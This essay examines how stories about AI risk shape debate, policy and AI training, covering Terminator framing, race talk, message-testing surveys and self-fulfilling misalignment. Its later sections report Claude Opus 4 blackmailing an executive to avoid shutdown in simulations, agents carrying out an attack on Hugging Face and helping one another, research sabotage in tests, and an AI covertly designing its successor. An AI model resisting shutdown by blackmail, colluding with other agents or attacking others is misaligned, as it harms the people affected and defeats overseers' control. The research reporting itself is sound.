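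The point about honesty is good, but listeners take more from the film than those two possibilities. In Entman's account, a frame can also suggest a remedy, and the remedy in *The Terminator* is to fight the machines or destroy them before they become self-aware. Someone who expects Skynet may see little use in audits and may not worry about the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and his co-authors describe. skluug acknowledges that some researchers expect other kinds of failure, but the short answer "yes" leaves them out.

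A short summary of a survey can make its findings sound more like *The Terminator*. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says that the median AI researcher sees "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". His summary of the AI Impacts survey leaves out disempowerment, which the question also covered.

Films may still help win support. skluug cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who credits *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* with helping to persuade American politicians of both parties to support asteroid defence. But people had also recently seen a comet hit Jupiter on the news, so it is hard to tell how much the films added. Ord was not optimistic about repeating this success with other risks.

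### "That's only science fiction"

The resemblance to a film also makes the risk easy to dismiss. The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses it this way in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). According to *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025), he often calls critics "Luddites" or "communists" and links their views to Frankenstein and the Terminator.

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, says the public fears that AI systems will come alive, realise they are being exploited and wipe out humanity. In an October interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), he called this "complete and absolute nonsense". He worries more about cybersecurity and product liability.

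Kaplan may well be right about that story, but the main expert arguments don't depend on AI being conscious or resentful. The view he criticizes does have some support in academic work, however. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found that a considerable proportion linked the loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or similar mental states. Their sample leaves out books and blogs, where they acknowledge that most of this debate takes place, so the proportion may be quite different among the best-known arguments.

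Critics make a more useful case when they identify which premise they think is false. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against this, because OpenAI's agents recognised that the attack was unethical and carried it out anyway. Franzen also argues that people would have equally powerful AI systems on their side. That could work only if those systems stay loyal to people, but OpenAI's agents were inclined to help one another.

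### Abundance as a reason to hurry

Supporters of fast development use the abundance story to argue against regulation. Andreessen writes that "everything good is downstream of growth" and that more technology can solve any material problem. President Trump wrote in September 2026 that AI would drive more economic growth than oil, gold or the internet, as Digi24's *„Dacă-l construiești pe Frankenstein, oprește-te*, a Romanian article based on The Guardian's reporting, relates. The argument goes roughly like this:

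1. AI will make people much richer and healthier.
2. Each year of delay costs a year of those benefits.
3. Regulation causes delay.
4. So governments should not regulate AI.

The conclusion doesn't follow if regulation makes people more likely to get the benefits. Suppose AI would bring benefits worth 100 units a year for the next 50 years, but there is a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys all of them. Building it now is worth 90% of 5,000, or 4,500. Waiting a year leaves 49 years of benefits, worth 4,900 if all goes well, so waiting is better if it cuts the chance of disaster below about 8.2%. These figures are invented, but they show that a short delay can be worthwhile even if it makes AI only slightly safer.

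There are two good objections to this calculation. Someone who dies during the year of delay from a disease that AI would have cured gains nothing from the later benefits. The risk also may not fall if only one country waits.

The calculation also adds up the benefits without regard to who receives them. Andreessen relies on markets to spread them, calling markets "how we take care of people we don't know". But people earn money in a market by selling something, and wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

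### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Critics suspect AI companies of warning about extinction for their own benefit. Some say the warnings are advertising, because a product that could end the world must be very powerful. The science writer Philip Ball calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself" in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. He adds in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators.

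In the other version, the companies want regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit them and keep out smaller rivals. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an AI takeover. He told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI" is the biggest danger, because AI will control what information people see.

The evidence that extinction warnings serve as advertising for AI companies is weak. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, 2025) note that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, as the warnings became more common. But they see no evidence that the warnings caused the investment, since the success of ChatGPT could explain both. They also note that many academics who don't share the companies' interests signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Uuk works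 at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI training in 2023, so this group has a stake in the argument too.

Regulatory capture is a more serious concern because it can happen even if the companies are sincere. Suppose a law requires every AI company to pay for a $5 million audit. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of that, but a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Lawmakers could exempt companies whose systems are too weak to be dangerous, so the details of a law matter more than the motives of whoever asked for it. A company's motives are a reason to check its claims carefully, but they can't show that the danger isn't real.

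### Frankenstein in Washington

All these uses appeared together in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the 8th and Evan Hubinger estimated the risk of extinction. Coxon said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

Coxon was soon on television. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected his forecast but defended him against false claims about his career, including that he was an entry-level employee. Coxon later told the public that slowing down could reduce the risk to 0%, though this would take radical action. That claim is just as hard to support as a confident prediction of extinction, since nobody knows how to rule out every failure.

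Days after the resignation, Dario Amodei published an essay asking AI companies and governments to coordinate on slowing the progress of the most advanced models. He warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies also called for more regulation, according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*.

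Trump replied that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and implied that only China would gain from a slowdown. His vice-president, JD Vance, said that companies begging for regulation seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse".

Vance then turned to a much older story about a dangerous creation, saying, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop" (NDTV, *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*). He also wanted companies like Anthropic to give other businesses tools to defend against AI-powered hacking. Unlike Trump, he conceded that the danger might be real, and he said he had heard that Amodei was sincere and not seeking regulatory capture. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, calls this a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to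 move beyond Trumpism.

Vance asks a fair question, because a company that believes its product could kill everyone owes the public an explanation for continuing to build it. But his remedy doesn't solve the problem Amodei describes. If one company stops, its competitors carry on, which is why Amodei asked for coordination. Vance dismissed that as a "one-world governance structure".

Other leaders were more receptive. António Guterres, the head of the United Nations, called for closer international cooperation and common standards, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, supported slowing down the most advanced AI, according to the Swedish article *Bygger ni Frankenstein* in Realtid.

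In November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported a warning from Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by demanding a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The table shows how the danger people focus on leads to the remedy they propose.

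| | What is the danger? | Who should act? | What should they do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI that improves too fast to control | Companies and governments together | Slow down and let in outside observers |
| Vance | Companies that build what they fear | Those companies | Stop, and share defensive tools |
| Trump | Falling behind China | The president | Keep building, and stop individual abuses |
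| Ansari | Companies racing towards superintelligence | Congress | Pause development and ban superintelligence |

The warnings drew much attention, but in November TVW still described the American approach as voluntary. Companies could let intelligence agencies examine their most advanced models before release, but no strict industry-wide mandate required them to.

### "It's coming anyway"

Wang began his warning with "Superintelligence is arriving", but he also asked the industry to question the assumption that it is inevitable. That assumption matters because people who accept it have no reason to debate whether superintelligence should be built.

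Oldenburg and Papyshev examined three manifestos: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto, and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on the harm AI does to marginalised people today. They asked of each what future it describes, who wins and loses, how AI fits into the history of technology, and how much people can still change. They conclude that all three groups present AI's path as predetermined, which narrows the policies people consider. Those who fear extinction want centralised control, Andreessen's side rejects regulation, and some critics of present harms regard reform as futile.

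The manifestos don't fit this conclusion very well. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt AI development, DAIR argues that communities can refuse harmful systems, and Andreessen attacks regulators because he thinks they could stop progress. All three therefore believe that people have a choice. MIRI does treat the result of building superintelligence with current methods as nearly certain, but it leaves open the decision whether to build it. Three texts are also too few to represent three movements.

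Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study that is better evidence of the habit they describe. In it, Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four countries presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. But the countries described different paths for it, so even governments that call AI inevitable think they can influence how it develops.

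Claims of inevitability often contain a prediction about a rival. "If we stop, China will build it" could be true, but it depends on what the Chinese government would do if America proposed that both countries stop. Negotiators could learn more by making the offer. Similarly, when a company says superintelligence will arrive whatever it does, the claim depends on what other companies would do if it stopped.

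### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its claim that fearmongering about existential risks is "not constructive". Some experts had already made similar points. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one said that superintelligence is easy to talk about because the books on it contain such good stories, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk.

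Marcus revived the complaint in September 2026, writing that constant attention to the end of the world had made AI's real harms worse. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) suggests this could happen when people who overstate what AI can do encourage hospitals and armies to use systems that aren't ready.

Distraction could mean that people care less about AI's present harms after hearing that it might cause extinction. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The experiments took place in February, May and June 2024. All participants were in the United States, except for half of those in May, who were British.

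One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The texts were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much impact they would have.

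The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential threats differed from the control group's. Bold figures remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | **+0.28** | | **+0.25** |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | **+0.18** | | +0.12 |
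| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the warnings distracted people, the figures in the last three rows should be negative, but only one is. That figure just missed statistical significance and did not reappear in the larger June experiment. The warnings made existential harm seem slightly more possible, with a rise of 0.28, or 7% of the distance between the ends of a five-point scale. In the June experiment, participants in every group still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

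These results are good evidence against a large, immediate distraction effect. But on separate rating scales, people can report more concern about every risk at once, whereas a parliament that spends a day on extinction can't spend the same day on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, also notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Participants read five short items once, which is very different from reading similar news for months.

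Bareis and colleagues believe that institutions have been distracted from present harms. They cite von der Leyen, who repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a 2023 speech, and a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for AI models and made large companies liable for harm. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. These examples show that politicians took up the subject, but not that they did less about present harms as a result. During the same period, the European Union passed its AI Act, which Oldenburg and Papyshev describe as focused on present harms.

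Near-term and existential dangers also overlap. In November 2026, Heidy Khlaaf told WIRED that people often discuss extinction without measurable evidence, according to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*. She wanted experts to assess the danger of using AI in the operation of nuclear systems, where she fears catastrophic failures. A rule against this use would reduce a near-term risk and perhaps an existential one too.

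### Which messages make people want to act?

People may accept that a danger is real and still do nothing. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, therefore asked which messages would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a politician. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and want the public to press for rules that reduce AI risks, including extinction.

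They surveyed 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025. The team wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, and asked every respondent 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling, so each person saw a typical message three or four times. A message scores well if people choose it as the best much more often than as the worst. The themes came out as follows:

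- **Jobs** scored highest.
- **Children** also scored well, and its three messages performed the most consistently.
- **Weapons of mass destruction** had a modest effect.
- **Inequality** and **mental health** were more often among the least persuasive.
- **Existential risk** scored lowest. It came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

The method forces people to choose, so they cannot rate everything as important. But it measures only relative appeal, so the message in last place might still persuade many people if they saw it alone. The researchers also did not observe whether anyone signed a petition. In their focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

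Three messages are also too few to represent a theme. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that made a user doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. Without it, respondents would have chosen mental health messages as best and worst about equally often. A better message about extinction might likewise have improved that theme's position, though the theme was far behind.

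Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers they have never experienced. They say they haven't tested these explanations for AI. Avoiding reminders of death fits their results poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death and did better than those about extinction. The lack of personal experience fits better, since nearly everyone has experience of work or childhood.

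The results are compatible with those of Hoes and Gilardi, because a headline can make extinction seem slightly more possible without making anyone want to write to a politician about it. Neither study compared a warning that mentions *The Terminator* with one that doesn't, so skluug's advice remains untested. The studies also didn't test whether promises of abundance make people oppose regulation.

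Both studies also took place before the events of 2026, when people inside the AI companies gave warnings and AI agents had already broken into a real business. Franzen cites a Blue Rose Research poll dated 9 September, which one commentator took as showing a year's worth of change in attitudes in a single week. Coxon had resigned only the day before that date, so his warning can't explain a change that took a week. Critics have also accused Blue Rose, which is aligned with the Democrats, of asking leading questions about AI.

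Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to start with jobs and children, then use public pressure to win safety tests, independent audits and legal liability. These measures could also reduce the risk of extinction. They warn that the campaign could stall after an easy success, such as an age limit for chatbots. skluug would probably object that campaigners who mainly fear extinction but talk only about jobs are hiding their real reason. Campaigners could avoid this by mentioning both, but no one has yet tested whether doing so persuades people.

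## Can a scenario change the future it describes?

A prediction that persuades people can change what they do, and so affect whether it comes true. This effect is called reflexivity. If customers hear that a sound bank is about to fail, they may rush to withdraw their money and cause the failure. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. A warning can also prevent what it describes, as when a town hears that it will flood and builds a higher sea wall.

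The same prediction can both help bring about the future it describes and help prevent it. Suppose a newspaper reports that AI will replace insurance clerks within five years. School-leavers stop applying for the jobs, so insurers run short of beginners and buy the software sooner. But the clerks' union may read the same article and win a law that limits dismissals.

### How promises attract money and people

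Sociologists of expectations, such as Harro van Lente, study how promises help to create the technology they describe. The process goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers or companies promise a useful technology.
2. Investors and governments pay for it, and talented people move into the field.
3. The promise becomes an obligation. Its makers have to deliver, and their rivals feel they have to keep up.
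4. Any progress makes the promise more believable and attracts more money.

If institutions organise around the promise, it can become a sociotechnical imaginary. But unmet promises can also reduce funding. Funding for AI fell sharply in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, after researchers had promised more than they could deliver.

Sarma and colleagues apply the same reasoning to forecasts of AGI. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. Their main example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if its chips improved more slowly than the law predicted. The industry's 1994 roadmap used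 the law as its baseline, so suppliers, chip makers and investors could plan for the same date.

This is good evidence that a forecast can coordinate an industry, but a shared target can't make something physically impossible happen. Sarma and colleagues also don't estimate how much AGI forecasts have sped up AI. They rate investment as one of the more robust signs of where AI is heading, because it shows that companies expect progress soon. Their own argument weakens this conclusion, because if forecasts help attract that investment, anyone who counts both as evidence is partly counting the same opinion twice.

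Warnings can also attract money. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants work on AGI to stop, had done more than anyone to speed it up, by interesting people in AGI and helping the AI company DeepMind get funding. This is one person's opinion, but it is plausible, because someone who hears that a machine could take over the world may conclude that they should build it first.

### Can talk of a race start one?

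Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way. Governments and companies that believe they are racing have a reason to neglect safety and avoid cooperation, and their rivals may respond in the same way.

Whether talk can have this effect depends on what the competitors want. The invented figures below show what a company gains from being careful or racing, given what its rival does.

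| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 6 | 4 |

Both companies do best when both are careful. But if a false story about a race convinces each that there is more than a 50% chance the other is racing, each does better on average by racing too. They then start a real race, in which both get 4 instead of 10, and each sees the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

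Now suppose that racing against a careful rival is worth 12 instead of 6, because the winner takes the whole market. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so the companies will race even if nobody calls it a race. Changing the story would not help them, but a treaty or law that changed the payoffs might.

Governments have adopted the language of a race. The White House titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and in September 2026 President Trump cited competition with China as a reason not to slow down. It is much harder to show that the language caused the competition. China's government had already announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and companies had commercial reasons to compete. More plausibly, talk of a race makes it harder to propose restraint without seeming to want to lose.

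The Cold War shows that a mistaken belief can influence such a contest. In the late 1950s many American politicians thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 American intelligence had found that the United States was ahead, but the country still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Belief in a Soviet lead had helped create support for a build-up, though both countries had many other reasons to arm.

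### Did *The Day After* change Reagan's mind?

*The Day After* is the usual example of a frightening story that did some good. The film shows a nuclear war and its aftermath in and around Lawrence, Kansas. About 100 million Americans watched ABC's broadcast on 20 November 1983. President Ronald Reagan had seen it the month before and wrote in his diary that it was very effective and "left me greatly depressed".

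In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate their short- and medium-range ground-launched missiles. According to a popular story, Reagan then sent the film's director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram saying the film had played a part. Meyer has called the telegram a myth.

The diary is good evidence that the film upset Reagan, but not that it changed his policy. He concluded in the same entry that America needed a deterrent and had to make sure there was never a nuclear war, but he had believed both before. He had proposed eliminating medium-range missiles in 1981, and had said in 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Other influences included a NATO exercise in November 1983 that alarmed some Soviet officials, and the arrival in power in 1985 of Gorbachev, who was far more willing to negotiate than his predecessors. The film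 may have made Reagan feel the danger more strongly, but nobody can say whether the treaty would have failed without it.

The film seems to have affected the public less than many people expected. Surveys before and after the broadcast found little change in Americans' opinions on defence policy. Many viewers already feared nuclear war, so they may have learned little from the film. Surveys taken so soon afterwards would miss any effect that took years to appear.

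### Do stories about hostile AI make AI hostile?

Stories can influence AI systems more directly, because companies train language models on them. In the first main stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, much of it from the internet. In the second, post-training, the company trains it to behave as a helpful assistant. If most writing about AI describes machines that lie and resist being switched off, the model may learn to predict that an AI assistant would behave that way, and then behave that way itself when acting as one. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

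A test that Anthropic ran in 2025 made the idea widely known. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* describes how researchers gave the model Claude Opus 4 control of the email system at an invented company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to take the model offline, and implied that he was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail him in up to 96% of such scenarios, and models from other developers sometimes did the same. These were all simulations, and Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported no evidence of such behaviour in real use at the time.

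On 8 May 2026 Anthropic said it believed the original source of Claude's blackmail behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Euronews (2026) took this to mean fictional stories, but internet text also includes news articles, forum posts and research on AI risk. Some people used the announcement against those who warn about AI. Elon Musk asked, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Yudkowsky, and then added, "Maybe me too" (Thubron, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online*). Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026) concluded that the social benefit of a positive world view had never been higher.

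### What Anthropic's experiments show

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give the evidence behind the announcement. They considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or had merely failed to correct what the model learned in pretraining. They favour the second explanation, because most of the safety training at the time consisted of conversations and did not cover situations in which the model could act on its own. Two results support them:

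- In a test where the AI could sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. This suggests that the good behaviour was partly attached to the name.
- When the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and on stories about admirable AI, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail.

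Neither result shows that hostile stories caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without removing the cause of a problem. The model could also have learned from stories about human blackmailers. The scenario supplies a threat, a secret and a way to use it, as many thrillers do, so blackmail is a predictable next step. To test Anthropic's explanation directly, researchers would have to train an otherwise identical model without the hostile AI text and run the same test. Kutasov and colleagues say only that science fiction was the "most likely" source.

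Some other kinds of training data also reduced misalignment more efficiently than stories did. Training the model on examples in which it only declined to misbehave reduced misalignment from 22% to 15%, but adding reasons for declining reduced it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised people on their own ethical dilemmas produced the same improvement.

### Training models on different stories

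Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to the missing experiment in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four small language models that differed mainly in what they had read about AI. The first received ordinary internet text. The second received text from which the researchers had removed most writing about AI and about hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000. The other two received ordinary text plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. The documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots.

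The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions, divided into two sets. Each question had two possible answers, one of them misaligned. They based one question on a passage from *AI 2027* in which an AI secretly designs its successor to serve its own goals. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set, but the researchers wrote none for the second. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer.

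| What the model read | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to unfamiliar questions and mostly survived post-training, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. Guessing would give the misaligned answer half the time, so 51% is close to chance. After post-training, the model trained with the bad examples did better than the one trained with ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the harmful effect was larger, and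 some of it survived post-training.

The filtered model is the best evidence that existing writing about AI does harm. But the filter removed neutral and favourable writing as well as hostile stories, so the result doesn't show which kind was responsible. The researchers also had the resources for only one run of each kind, so they don't know how much the results would vary by chance. The models only chose between two written answers, which is very different from running a company's email, a longer task that these small models could not have managed. Nobody knows whether the effect grows or shrinks in the largest models.

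### Should people stop writing about dangerous AI?

Even if stories about hostile AI do make AI worse, avoiding discussion of the danger is a poor remedy. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* (the term for fictions that make themselves real) weakly favours leaving stories like Skynet's out of training data, but argues against removing the reasoning about why an AI might seek power. A model could learn the same lesson from the Spanish conquest of the Americas, or look up the missing arguments once it had internet access.

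The experiments also suggest that models benefit from training on text about temptation. Many of the good examples that Tice and colleagues used describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it. A story without such a choice might therefore help less, though Kutasov and colleagues think that any stories about kind and ethical AI may be enough. AI companies choose their models' training data, and can add millions of such documents without asking novelists or researchers to change what they write.

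### Why a successful warning looks like a failed forecast

If people act on a warning and nothing bad happens, critics can say that the danger was never real. But that outcome is weak evidence either way. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be sound or a false alarm. If it is sound, the chance of disaster is 60% if nobody acts and 10% if people do. If it is a false alarm, the chance is 5% either way. When people act and no disaster follows, the probability that the warning was sound falls only from 50% to about 49%.

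| | People acted | Nobody acted |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no disaster if the warning was sound | 90% | 40% |
| Chance of no disaster if it was a false alarm | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that the warning was sound, given no disaster | 49% | 30% |

If a predicted disaster doesn't happen even though nobody acted to prevent it, that is fairly strong evidence of a false alarm. But if people did act, its absence lowers the estimated probability that the danger was real only from 50% to 49%.

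Better evidence comes from checking each step between the warning and the outcome. Letters and minutes from the time can show whether anyone acted because of the warning, inspections can show whether the danger existed, and places that ignored the warning offer a comparison. Before 2000, programmers warned that software that stored years as two digits would fail. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Countries such as Italy did much less and also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But programmers had found and fixed many real faults, and countries that started late could use software that others had already repaired.

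Forecasters can make their forecasts easier to judge later by publishing two estimates, one for what happens if people act and one for what happens if they don't. They should also say what would count as acting. The *AI 2027* team's latest dates assume that nobody slows AI down, so the team should say how large a slowdown would have to be for a missed date not to count against the forecast.

Anthropic's blackmail test is an unusually easy case to check because researchers can run old and new models through the same scenario. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter post about the same research, states that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in that test. The danger in the simulation was real, and changes in training removed it there. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on similar scenarios, also reached a blackmail rate near zero and still misbehaved far more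 often than later models in situations unlike those in its training.
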